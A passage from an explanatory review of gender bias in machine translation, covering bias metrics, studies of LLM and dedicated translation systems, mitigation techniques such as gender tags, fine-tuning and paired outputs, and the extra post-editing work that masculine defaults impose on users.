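Here *p* is the share of translations that use a given gender, and *r* is the share expected under a chosen baseline. If 96% of translations are masculine and the baseline is 50%, the masculine score is (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92, which means masculine forms are 92% more common than expected. A score of zero means the share matches the baseline, and a negative score means the form is rarer than expected.

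The texts come from GAMBIT, a set of 9,805 short English passages that covers all 436 occupations in an international classification. The researchers searched more than 250,000 real texts but found usable examples for only 43 of the occupations. They then had the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the passages, and experts in gender studies and sociology removed any that were not fluent or not ambiguous. The same LLM identified the gender of each job title in the translations. In a separate check, it was right about 98% of the time in French and 99% in Greek.

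The team judged the translations by three yardsticks:

- **A norm of equality.** The expected share is 50% for each gender.
- **Labour statistics.** The expected share is the proportion of men or women in that occupation in France or Greece, from EU surveys between 2011 and 2023.
- **Stereotypes.** Ratings from 1975 sort jobs into masculine, neutral and feminine ones. They do not enter the formula. The researchers calculated GRAPE against the 50% norm for each group of jobs.

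The table gives masculine scores for four of the six systems, with French first and Greek second.

| System | All jobs, against 50% | All jobs, against labour statistics | Stereotypically feminine jobs, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.09 / 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.67 | −0.23 / −0.04 |
| M2M100 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.42 / 0.34 |
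| NLLB-1.3B | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.38 | −0.19 / 0.14 |

Based on its scores against the norm, Google Translate used the masculine in about 96% of its gendered translations in French and 98% in Greek. NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model, had the lowest scores but still used the masculine about 80% of the time. Jobs that people rated as neutral were translated as masculine almost as often as jobs in mining or building. Stereotypically feminine jobs were the only group with a near-even split between masculine and feminine translations.

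That balance is misleading, because few individual occupations were balanced. On average, the systems used one gender for more than 80% of the translations in 374 of the 436 occupations, and for every translation in 293 of them. They usually made nurses and midwives feminine, and judges and secondary-school teachers masculine. Most systems made secretaries masculine in French more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of secretaries in France are women. Like Farkas and Németh, the researchers found that the output matched stereotypes slightly better than it matched employment.

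GRAPE treats a rigid choice of gender as bias, whereas Farkas and Németh's score does not. Suppose 60% of an occupation's workers are men and a system always uses the masculine. The system would score 0 on Farkas and Németh's measure, because no fixed answer does better, and (1 − 0.6) / 0.6, or 0.67, on GRAPE. GRAPE is more relevant to representational harm, since the translations leave out the women who make up 40% of the occupation. However, its scores become very large when the expected share is tiny, so they are hard to compare across occupations.

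### Following the pronoun or guessing?

WinoMT's accuracy score also has a weakness. A system that makes everyone masculine will be right about half the time without taking any account of the pronoun. To detect this, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed *minimal-pair accuracy*. They took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun:

- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books."
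- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books."

The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a system gets the gender right in both sentences, for example by translating "librarian" into Italian as "la bibliotecaria" for a woman and "il bibliotecario" for a man. A system that always chose the masculine form would score zero. The older translation model mBART chose the correct gender in 61% of all WinoMT sentences, but got both sentences right in only 38% of pairs.

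In March 2026, Manna and colleagues applied the measure to Llama 2 and two translation models built from it. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on translations and other text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, here mostly about translation. Llama 2 got both sentences right in 13% of pairs and TowerBase in 12%, so further training on text alone had not helped. TowerInstruct got both right in 37%.

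Accuracy for women rose from 23% in Llama 2 to 52% in the instruction-tuned TowerInstruct, while accuracy for men fell from 81% to 73%. When "they" replaced "he" and "she", the masculine share, which the researchers call *prior bias*, was 85% for Llama 2 and 75% for TowerInstruct. Instruction tuning seemed to improve the use of context and weaken the masculine default.

A larger study from November 2026, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues), complicates that conclusion. It tested five models translating from English into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The ranges below cover the four languages.

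| Model (year of its paper) | Both sentences of a pair correct | Masculine share when the source has "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 13–20% | 81–87% |
| TowerInstruct (2024), built from Llama 2 | 33–47% | 73–78% |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 10–24% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 (2025), built from Gemma 2 | 43–72% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus (2026), built from Gemma 2 | 64–87% | 89–93% |

TowerPlus made the best use of the pronoun but also had the strongest masculine default, so better use of clues does not necessarily weaken the default. In Spanish, it got both sentences right in 87% of pairs, so its accuracy on those sentences was at least 87%. The best commercial system in 2019 scored 59% on the full Spanish test. But when the pronoun was "they", TowerPlus made the person masculine 93% of the time.

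Stereotypes can still override an explicit pronoun in a widely used product. The November paper shows that on 26 July 2026, ChatGPT used the feminine "la governante" for a housekeeper referred to as "he".

The same researchers also looked for the part of the model that uses the pronoun. An LLM calculates its attention weights in hundreds of small components called *attention heads*. The researchers ranked these heads by how much weight they gave to the pronoun while the model was producing the job title. They then switched off up to 20 of the highest-ranking heads and checked whether the model still favoured the correct article, such as "la" over "il". They used only pairs that the model had originally translated correctly.

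In TowerInstruct's Italian translations, switching off 4 of 1,024 attention heads reversed the preference in 74% of feminine cases but only 10% of masculine ones. TowerPlus was more robust. Switching off 7 of its 672 heads changed the preference to the masculine in 27% of feminine cases, and to the feminine in under 1% of masculine ones. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation between attention and feminine pronouns in the March paper, because the researchers changed the model and observed the result. It supports the idea that a feminine pronoun has to override a masculine default. However, the ranking misses heads that pick up the pronoun's information indirectly, and masculine signals may travel by a route the team did not look for.

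### Ambiguous people in recent translations

WinoMT's sentences follow a template, but the masculine default also appears in more natural text. For *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a linguist marked the gender of every word referring to a person in a set of English sentences from a speech-translation corpus and in their Italian translations. These words included pronouns such as "I" and "you" as well as job titles. When a translation gave a gender to someone whose gender was ambiguous, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times (86% masculine), and mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times (88%).

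Some choices were inconsistent within a sentence. In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct translated "dry" with a feminine adjective and "nice" with a masculine one, although both describe the same person. The researchers ran this model at a low temperature, 0.2, so their count may exaggerate its underlying bias. However, most people use translation software at the setting its developer chose and see only the output.

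Larger commercial systems had similar results in early 2025. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, wrote 480 ambiguous English sentences, such as "The clever assistant finished the work", and labelled the translations by hand. Across Greek, German and Spanish, GPT-4o used the masculine in 77% of sentences on average, Google Translate in 71% and DeepL in 70%. These figures are lower than the GRAPE results partly because women dominate a third of the jobs tested, and partly because the totals include mistranslations. In Dutch, however, 75% of GPT-4o's translations were neutral, since most Dutch job titles apply to any gender.

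The newest general-purpose models in these tests are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all from 2025. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) included them in a test of translation from Basque into Spanish and French. The researchers adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences. Basque has no gendered pronouns, so the sentences no longer had the original gender clues, and every occupation was ambiguous. The researchers compared the translations with figures from the Basque public employment service.

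All the systems overused the masculine, most of all for housekeepers. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque figures, yet the average masculine GRAPE score in Spanish was 23.4, which corresponds to about 85% masculine translations. The score is so high partly because the expected masculine share was only 3.5%. Tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers also tended to be translated as masculine. Nurses were the only occupation that several models consistently translated as feminine.

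This differs from the results for English, where systems often translate "housekeeper" as feminine regardless of the pronoun. The stereotype a system reproduces can therefore depend on the source language, and a test in English is a poor guide to results for other source languages.

Murillo and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the share of feminine translations and the share of women in each occupation. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

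| System | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-5 had the highest correlation in Spanish, but this does not make it balanced, because a system can use the feminine somewhat more often for nurses than for builders and still use the masculine far too often for both. The team ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change the result. These models are no longer the strongest available in late 2026, so the results describe 2025 systems and may not hold for their successors.

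In the opposite direction, the researchers checked whether systems translated sentences about men into Basque better than matching sentences about women. Most differences were small and could have arisen by chance. The effect is large when a system has to add a gender and much smaller when it can leave one out.

### Do automatic quality scores favour one gender?

Developers often use software to judge translations, because human judges are slow and expensive. A *quality estimation* metric scores a translation using only the source text and the translation itself, with no human translation for comparison. If such a metric scores "el doctor" higher than "la doctora" when the source doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, developers who use it to choose between systems may end up favoring those that use masculine forms.

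According to *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 study by Zaranis and colleagues had already demonstrated gender bias in these metrics. To examine it on a larger scale, Filandrianos and colleagues translated each GAMBIT passage into a masculine and a feminine version, identical except for the gender of the job title and the words that agree with it. The set covers English, Turkish and Finnish as source languages and 11 target languages, with 8,771 passages for each of the 33 language pairs.

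Both versions are equally correct, so a fair metric should give them nearly the same score. The researchers measure the difference as a percentage of the metric's observed range:

Difference = |score of masculine version − score of feminine version| / range × 100

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so this number gives the size of a preference but not its direction. Comparing the two scores directly shows whether a metric favours women or men in a particular job. An average over all jobs could hide a preference for masculine engineers and feminine nurses.

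An LLM produced the test versions. A second LLM checked a tenth of them and judged that only the gender differed in more than 90% of cases for every target language except Icelandic (87%). People who reviewed about 100 of the apparent failures found that most were legitimate changes in grammatical agreement.

### Non-binary people in the tests

Most of these tests contain no one who is identifiably non-binary. WinoMT has 240 sentences with a neutral label, but Stanovsky and colleagues do not present them as being about non-binary people. Minimal pairs contrast only "he" and "she". Partly because labour statistics cover only men and women, GRAPE leaves out neutral translations, which made up less than 15% of the output in the Greek and French study. A system that nearly always translated neutrally and used the masculine in the few remaining cases would therefore get the worst possible score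 against the 50% norm.

*GENDEROUS* partly covers non-binary people with 30 additional sentences such as "The assistant finished their work", in which "their" may refer to a non-binary person or leave the gender open. When GPT-4o translated these sentences into Greek, German and Spanish, it made the person masculine in 83% to 87% of them. Newer test sets address these cases more directly, including FairTranslate for text about non-binary people and mGeNTE for gender-neutral translation.

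On WinoMT, a system can get a perfect score on every "he" and "she" sentence without producing a form for a non-binary person. Avoiding gender can lower its score, because WinoMT counts a translation as an error if the software detects no gender in the job title, as with the French "l'analyste".

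## How do gender-aware fixes work?

A gender-aware fix can change the source sentence, the training data, the training objective, the prompt, the finished translation or the interface. Most fixes that researchers tested between 2018 and 2024 made systems follow "he" and "she" more reliably, often with little loss of overall quality. Few helped with ambiguous sentences, and nearly all allow for only two genders.

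| Fix | What changes | When | Gender options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender tags | The source sentence | Training and use | Masculine and feminine; one trial added neutral |
| Balanced fine-tuning | The model, through a short extra round of training | After the main training | Masculine and feminine |
| Filtered self-training | The training data | Training | Masculine and feminine |
| Adversarial training | The training objective | Fine-tuning | A scale from "he" to "she" |
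| Prompts | The instructions to an LLM | Use | Any that the user names and the model can produce |
| Correction layers | The finished translation | After translation | Masculine and feminine |
| Paired outputs | The interface | Display | Masculine and feminine |

### Tags in the source sentence

A *gender tag* is a marker that gives the model information missing from the source sentence. Vanmassenhove and colleagues labelled training sentences with the speaker's gender, so that a system could learn to translate "I am happy" as "Je suis heureuse" when the tag is feminine. Gender agreement improved, especially in languages that mark the speaker's gender. In French, however, the gains were inconsistent, and the tags also affected word choice.

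A single tag per sentence is not enough when the sentence mentions two people. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) therefore attached the tag to one word, as in "The developer (F) argued with the designer because she did not like the design."

When the team trained the model on sentences about one person each, a feminine tag on the developer tended to make the designer feminine too. WinoMT misses this error because it scores only the developer, so the researchers measured how much more often the second person's gender matched the tag than in the original model's translations. In Spanish, accuracy for the tagged person rose from 50% to 69%, but matches for the second person also rose, by 26 percentage points. When the training sentences instead mentioned two people with different tags, accuracy reached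 81% and matches for the second person rose by only 0.3 points.

Someone has to supply the tag, and in these tests it came from WinoMT's answer key. When the researchers had a language model identify whom the pronoun referred to and add the tag, it agreed with the answer key for 84% of the sentences, and Spanish accuracy was still 78%. An ambiguous sentence doesn't indicate the person's gender, so a tag can help there only if the user knows it.

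The team also tried a neutral tag. Spanish and German had no widely accepted neutral endings, so they used placeholders. In Spanish, for example, "the trainer" became "DEF entrenadorW_END". Engineers could in principle replace the placeholders with forms that people use, such as the Spanish "-e". The best version produced the right neutral form in 56.5% of Spanish sentences and 27.3% of German ones. The low scores are unsurprising because the model had never seen most of these neutral job titles in training.

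### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) wrote two sentences for each of 194 occupations, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated these 388 sentences into German, Spanish and Hebrew, then fine-tuned a model for each language. The fine-tuning took minutes on a single graphics processor.

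Accuracy on WinoMT rose by 14 to 19 points. With a second training set that contained none of WinoMT's occupations, it still rose by 11 points in German, 15 in Spanish and 5 in Hebrew, so the models had not simply memorised job titles.

The drawback is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses some of its general ability as it adapts to a narrow set of examples. In the German results, accuracy trades off against BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

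| English-to-German version | WinoMT accuracy (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 78.3 | 40.8 |
| Fine-tuned for longer | 85.3 | 36.5 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty for forgetting | 74.2 | 42.2 |
| Original translation, with genders chosen by the longer-trained model | 81.7 | 42.5 |

The penalty comes from a method called *elastic weight consolidation*:

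New loss = translation loss + *λ* Σ *F*ⱼ (*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ⱼ,old)²

The *loss* is the error that training is meant to reduce. Each *θ*ⱼ is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and *θ*ⱼ,old is its value before fine-tuning. *F*ⱼ estimates how much that number matters for ordinary translation, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Changing an important number therefore adds more to the loss than changing an unimportant one by the same amount.

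The method in the last row, *lattice rescoring*, leaves the original model unchanged. That model first translates the sentence. Software then lists every version of the translation that differs only in gender, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor", and the fine-tuned model selects the most probable one. Nothing else in the sentence can change, so overall quality hardly drops. The method also works on translations from a system whose inner workings are secret. When Saunders and Byrne applied it to Google Translate's 2019 output, accuracy rose from 59% to 80% in German and from 53% to 69% in Spanish.

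They also tried *counterfactual data*, which they made by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in real training sentences and having the original model translate the results. Accuracy rose by only 4 points in German and 3 in Spanish, and fell by 3 in Hebrew. One likely reason is that the original model's bias carried over into the new translations. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes earlier work by Marta Costa-jussà and Adrià de Jorge, who instead fine-tuned models on a gender-balanced set of real sentences from Wikipedia.

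The only pronouns in Saunders and Byrne's 388 sentences are "his" and "her". They left out non-binary forms because the languages in WinoMT had no widely accepted ones. They also excluded ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor had been busy", which they expected a system to translate in the masculine by convention.

### Filtered self-training, step by step

Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, tackled the imbalance in the training data. In their English-to-German data, 4.8% of the sentences had only masculine clues and 0.7% had only feminine ones. Their method, *self-training*, adds sentences that the model has translated itself. To keep the model from learning its own mistakes, they filtered the sentences twice:

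1. **Train a first model** on the existing pairs of sentences and translations.
2. **Filter the English.** Software searches English news text for "feminine" sentences. Each must have at least one feminine pronoun, no masculine pronouns and no masculine words from a list of 104 pairs such as "brother/sister". It collects "masculine" sentences in the same way.
3. **Translate** both sets with the first model.
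4. **Filter the translations.** Grammar software identifies the grammatical gender of each word. It discards a feminine sentence if the translation contains any masculine word, and a masculine sentence if the translation contains any feminine word.
5. **Balance** the two sets by shrinking the larger one.
6. **Train a final model** on the original data and both new sets.

For example, the sentence "She is my friend" contains "she" and nothing masculine, so it enters the feminine set at step 2. If the first model translates it into German as "Sie ist mein Freund", which makes the friend a man, the grammar software detects that "mein" and "Freund" are masculine and discards the pair. If the model instead produces "Sie ist meine Freundin", every gendered word is feminine, and the pair joins the training data. The final model learns from many such pairs that "she" should affect the words around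 it, so it is more likely to produce "Freundin" even in sentences that the first model got wrong.

The second filter is deliberately strict. It discarded a correct translation of "She had her share of sorrows that money could not comfort" because the German word for "share", "Anteil", is a masculine noun. Only 2% to 25% of the sentences remained, depending on the language. When the researchers checked a sample of German translations by hand, no translation with the wrong gender had passed the filter.

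This procedure cannot produce examples for a person who uses "they". "Alex is non-binary. They are a doctor" has no masculine or feminine pronoun, so step 2 leaves it out of both sets. Changing that rule would not be enough, because the grammar software in step 4 has no category for a new form such as the Spanish "profesore". Step 3 also requires the first model to produce the correct form at least occasionally, which Choubey and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely for genders other than masculine and feminine.

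The table shows the results on WinoMT. The recall gap is the percentage of men whose gender the system got right minus the same percentage for women.

| Target language | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Recall gap before | Recall gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5 | 85.4 | 18.8 | −0.3 |
| French | 66.2 | 71.0 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Italian | 38.8 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 41.3 |
| Russian | 34.1 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
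| Hebrew | 47.5 | 48.6 | 30.9 | 31.6 |

Overall translation quality hardly changed. The filtering and balancing mattered, because adding randomly chosen self-translated sentences raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points. But the gap between men and women closed only in German. In Italian, adding only the feminine sentences narrowed it much further, to 25 points, with slightly lower accuracy. Human reviewers confirmed the improvement in German and Italian but found none in Russian.

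### Adversarial training

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) changed the training objective instead of the data. They fine-tuned T5, a general-purpose language model, to translate from English into French and German. During training, a second model, the *adversary*, learned to predict gender from T5's internal representation of each sentence, with the gendered pronouns hidden. The training objective penalised T5 whenever its representation made this prediction easier. An association between "nurse" and women would help the adversary, so the penalty pushed T5 to weaken it.

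Each training step uses this combination:

∇*L*ₚ − proj(∇*L*ₚ onto ∇*L*ₐ) − *α*∇*L*ₐ

*L*ₚ is the translation error and *L*ₐ is the adversary's error. The gradient, ∇, shows how an error changes when T5's parameters change slightly. The first term improves the translation. Subtracting the projection removes the part of that improvement that would affect the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's predictions worse, and *α* controls how strongly it does so.

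The gap in *F*1 between men and women on WinoMT fell from 18.8 to 2.7 points in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German. Accuracy rose from about 54% to 65% in French and 73% in German. BLEU fell slightly in French and rose in German. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed in French but grew from 1.5 to 7.3 points in German. The initial 1.5-point gap may be misleading, because a model that translates almost everyone as masculine does about equally badly on both kinds of sentence. Saunders and Byrne observed this in their original Spanish model.

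Fleisig and Fellbaum defined gender using ten word pairs such as "he/she". They calculated the main direction in which T5's representations of the two words in each pair differed, and treated a sentence's position along that direction as its gender. A sentence about a non-binary person would have to fall somewhere between "he" and "she", where it would look the same as a sentence that doesn't specify gender.

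### Prompts and context

LLMs made it possible to request a particular gender form in ordinary language, without retraining the model. Half of the 2024 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues involved LLMs. Some tested prompts that asked for masculine, feminine or neutral forms, often with a few examples. LLMs can also use gender clues from much further away in a text. According to the review, dedicated translation models are typically limited to 512 tokens, compared with up to 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an LLM from 2024.

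*Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) describes two such prompts. One states that the source marks a person as male or female and instructs the model to preserve that clue for a Hindi reader. The other instructs the model to identify whom the pronoun refers to before translating. The paper also tested *reranking*, in which software chooses among several candidate translations. Most of the gain in gender accuracy came from ranking the candidates by gender, since ranking by quality alone barely changed it. On a targeted subset of sentences, however, ranking by gender alone reached only 29% accuracy with a GPT model and 32% with a Sarvam model.

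The Hindi prompts allow only for "male" and "female", but a user can also ask for neutral wording or a newly created ending, and researchers have written prompts for inclusive French. The model may not be able to comply with these requests. Prompting also helps only users who know there is a choice to make, and someone who can't read Spanish may not notice that "el doctor" is masculine.

Newer LLM-based translators follow pronouns better than most of these earlier systems. But of the models Manna and colleagues compared, TowerPlus followed pronouns best and also had the strongest masculine default, so ambiguous sentences remain a problem.

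### Fixes for speech

In speech translation, the speaker's voice is another possible clue. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a system for translating English into Spanish and Italian. In "Auto" mode, it infers the speaker's gender from the audio, but users can choose "Masculine" or "Feminine" instead. Its average gender accuracy was above 90% on MuST-SHE, a test based on TED talks. Both the paper and earlier research describe voice as an unreliable clue for some people, including transgender speakers and children. These speakers can use the manual modes to correct the system if either the masculine or the feminine form suits them.

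In September 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore presented HGAST, which corrects translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Its main purpose is to stop systems from using masculine verbs for female speakers. "I went" is the same for everyone in English, but in Hindi a man would use "gaya" and a woman "gayi". As Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) explains, the tool works in four steps:

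1. It infers the speaker's gender from their voice.
2. It examines the sentence structure to find the verb form that matches.
3. A language model substitutes approved words.
4. A final check looks for unwanted changes to the meaning, grammar or structure.

HGAST works on the output of existing systems, so developers don't need to retrain them. According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), its accuracy for female speakers was as high as 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi.

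Judging by these figures, women appear to benefit greatly when the software classifies their voices correctly. If it classifies a transgender woman's voice as male, the same process could replace a correct feminine verb with a masculine one. A non-binary speaker would get a masculine or feminine form based on how they sound. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues warn that inferring gender from voice pitch, clothing or physical features can force people into one of two categories.

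### Two translations instead of one

In December 2018, Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations for some gender-neutral queries. Previously, it gave only one, translating the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" with "he" and the same sentence about a nurse with "she". Google's announcement gave the example "o bir doktor", which now produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". According to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018), the feature initially covered phrases and sentences from Turkish into English, and single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The software first has to detect whether a query is gender-neutral, because some Turkish sentences about people specify gender.

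The feature is still limited. Google's help page *Get gendered translations* says that it covers single words in several languages but short phrases and sentences in fewer. A newer version of the page says that the feature doesn't work with every Google Translate option. The two translations appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine". In February 2025, Google Translate still gave the stereotyped translation of the Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse.

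When the software shows only one translation, it chooses the doctor's gender, and a user who can't read the language may never find out. Showing both versions lets the user see that the source didn't specify the doctor's gender and choose the right form if they know the doctor.

Offering two translations, labelled feminine and masculine, can suggest that no other options exist. These work for a non-binary person who accepts "he" or "she", but both misgender someone who accepts neither. Google said in 2018 that it was already thinking about non-binary gender, although the launch did not include it. According to its newer help page, saving a gender-specific translation saves "both feminine and masculine results", with no mention of a third.

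Sentences about several people create a further difficulty. In "The secretary was angry with the boss", either person could be a man or a woman. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods offered only two versions, one with two men and one with two women. The paper's own method lets the user choose a gender for each person.

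With *n* ambiguous people, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so generating each one separately would quickly become slow. The model instead produces one translation with both forms wherever they differ:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

Choosing the gender independently at each of the three places would give eight sentences, but half of them would be ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe". The model therefore also links each place to a person in the English sentence. "Secretario/secretaria" and "enojado/enojada" both belong to the secretary and must change together, which leaves the four correct versions. During training, one of the model's attention heads learns these links from labelled examples. The method should offer alternatives only when the sentence doesn't indicate the person's gender, so "She is a boss" should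 produce only "Ella es una jefa".

Garg and colleagues say they use "gender" to mean binary grammatical gender. Their notation would allow a third form in each set of brackets, but the training data would have to include it. Three forms would produce 3ⁿ combinations, or nine for the secretary and the boss, and the interface would have to present them clearly. The 2025 review notes that realistic sentences can already have more than ten alternatives.

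### Why no single fix has worked

In their 2025 review of 133 papers, Savoldi and colleagues found that 51 proposed a way to reduce bias, with "no clear winner" among them. Researchers had tested their methods on different problems and often in only a few languages, so their results are hard to compare. Savoldi and colleagues also argue that no single technical fix is likely to exist.

Many improvements may not carry over to ordinary use. Most of the research involved English, and 118 papers studied isolated sentences. Popular tests rely on artificial sentences and often on US employment figures. A method that helps translate "The engineer finished her work" into German may do little for a long document translated from Basque.

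People also disagree about what an unbiased translation would be. When the source doesn't reveal a doctor's gender, one user may want both masculine and feminine forms, while another may want neutral wording. More training cannot settle this, because someone must first decide what the model should aim for. Any answer will also need revising as attitudes and language change. Yet 50 of the 108 papers that explicitly addressed gender bias treated it as a purely technical or linguistic problem.

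Only 12 papers in the review surveyed potentially affected users, and all 12 considered non-binary language. Across the review, 105 papers treated gender as binary, which helps explain why so many fixes offer only two gender options.

The review argues for its conclusion from the state of the research but doesn't prove it, and the conclusion is compatible with progress on narrower tasks such as following a pronoun. The review discusses personalisation as one possible direction, in which the software learns each user's preferences. This could help people who translate texts about themselves, but it would involve collecting sensitive information about gender. A stored preference also wouldn't indicate how to refer to anyone else in the text.

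## Which groups benefit when occupational stereotypes are reduced?

Women in jobs that people associate with men have the most to gain, because translation systems get their gender wrong most often. Men in jobs associated with women can also gain, depending on the fix. Non-binary people who use neither masculine nor feminine forms gain nothing directly from a fix that offers only those two.

One correction can help several people in different ways. Suppose a hospital translates its staff page into Spanish, and a fix changes the word for a surgeon named Ana from "el cirujano" to "la cirujana". Ana is the *person described*, and the page now refers to her correctly. The *user* is the employee who ran the translation and no longer has to correct the word. The *reader* is a patient, who may get a slightly different idea of who becomes a surgeon. Researchers have measured the first two benefits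 much more directly than the third.

### Women in jobs typed as male

The masculine default and the stereotype that engineers are men both make machine translation more likely to misgender a woman engineer. The two biases also combine in translations from genderless languages. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation from languages such as Persian, Indonesian and Finnish, and found that Google Translate and GPT-4 used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones in contexts of leadership and professional success.

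A correct feminine form makes a woman visible, but in some languages it can also lower her status. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) reports that the Italian ending "-essa" is slightly derogatory. In one experiment it describes, people found a woman introduced as "professoressa" less persuasive than one introduced as "professore". In Russian, Serbian and Polish, a feminine job title can suggest lower status, rural speech or "wife of". Some women therefore prefer the masculine title, and a system that always matches the title to the person's gender will get theirs wrong.

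### What a wrong form costs the user

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much extra work a user has to do to get feminine forms. In the study, 88 people (74 professional translators and 14 high-school students) corrected, or *post-edited*, Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German.

The researchers used sets of 250 sentences from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks. Participants had to make the people in a sentence either all feminine or all masculine, and otherwise fix only essential errors. Each participant edited about 15 sentences into the feminine and 15 different ones into the masculine. The group as a whole produced both versions of every sentence.

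| Target language and text | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender clear | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, TED talks, speaker's gender unclear | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender unclear | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, Wikipedia, gender unclear | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
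| German, Wikipedia, gender unclear | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender unclear (students) | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min | 221 | 64 |

Feminine versions took an average of 35 seconds per sentence, compared with 16 for masculine ones. They also needed about three times as many edits (12.7 per 100 words, compared with 4.0). The gap was smallest when the English sentence made the person's gender clear, but feminine versions still took 36% longer. The relative gap was larger for the students than for the professionals working on the same kind of text, because the students changed little except the gendered words.

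Savoldi and colleagues then estimated what a professional would charge for an average Italian set of 5,629 words. They assumed a full rate of €0.09 per word and a common price scale, under which translators earn 35% of that rate for up to 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for 10 to 20. The feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. If the translator instead charged a flat 35%, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would not be paid for the extra work on the feminine version.

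The €25 difference depends heavily on where the price scale changes. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words, just above the threshold. Two of the three Italian sets needed about 8, so on their own they would have cost the same in either gender. The extra time is therefore better evidence of harm than the extra money.

The study measured the extra work that bias caused in one system and did not test a fix. How much work a fix would save would depend on how it worked. If Google Translate used the feminine for half of the ambiguous sentences, women would have less to correct and men would have more, with little change in the total. Following the gender clues in the source, or letting the user choose a gender, could reduce the work for both.

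A better BLEU score is also a poor predictor of the time saved. The researchers compared the extra work on each feminine version with the gap in its BLEU score and found only a weak correlation, −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time.

Savoldi and colleagues left out neutral and newly created forms because these are not standardised and participants would have differed in how well they knew them. The time taken would then have depended on both the system's bias and the effort of producing an unfamiliar form, and separating the two would have required more tools and money. This is a reasonable choice for a controlled comparison, but the study therefore does not estimate the extra work for a user who needs a non-binary form, which other researchers have examined separately. A non-binary person who uses feminine forms faces the same extra work as a woman.

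### Men in jobs typed as female

A male nurse usually has less to gain than a woman engineer, because the masculine default works in his favour even when the occupational stereotype doesn't. Whether he benefits depends partly on which bias developers try to reduce.

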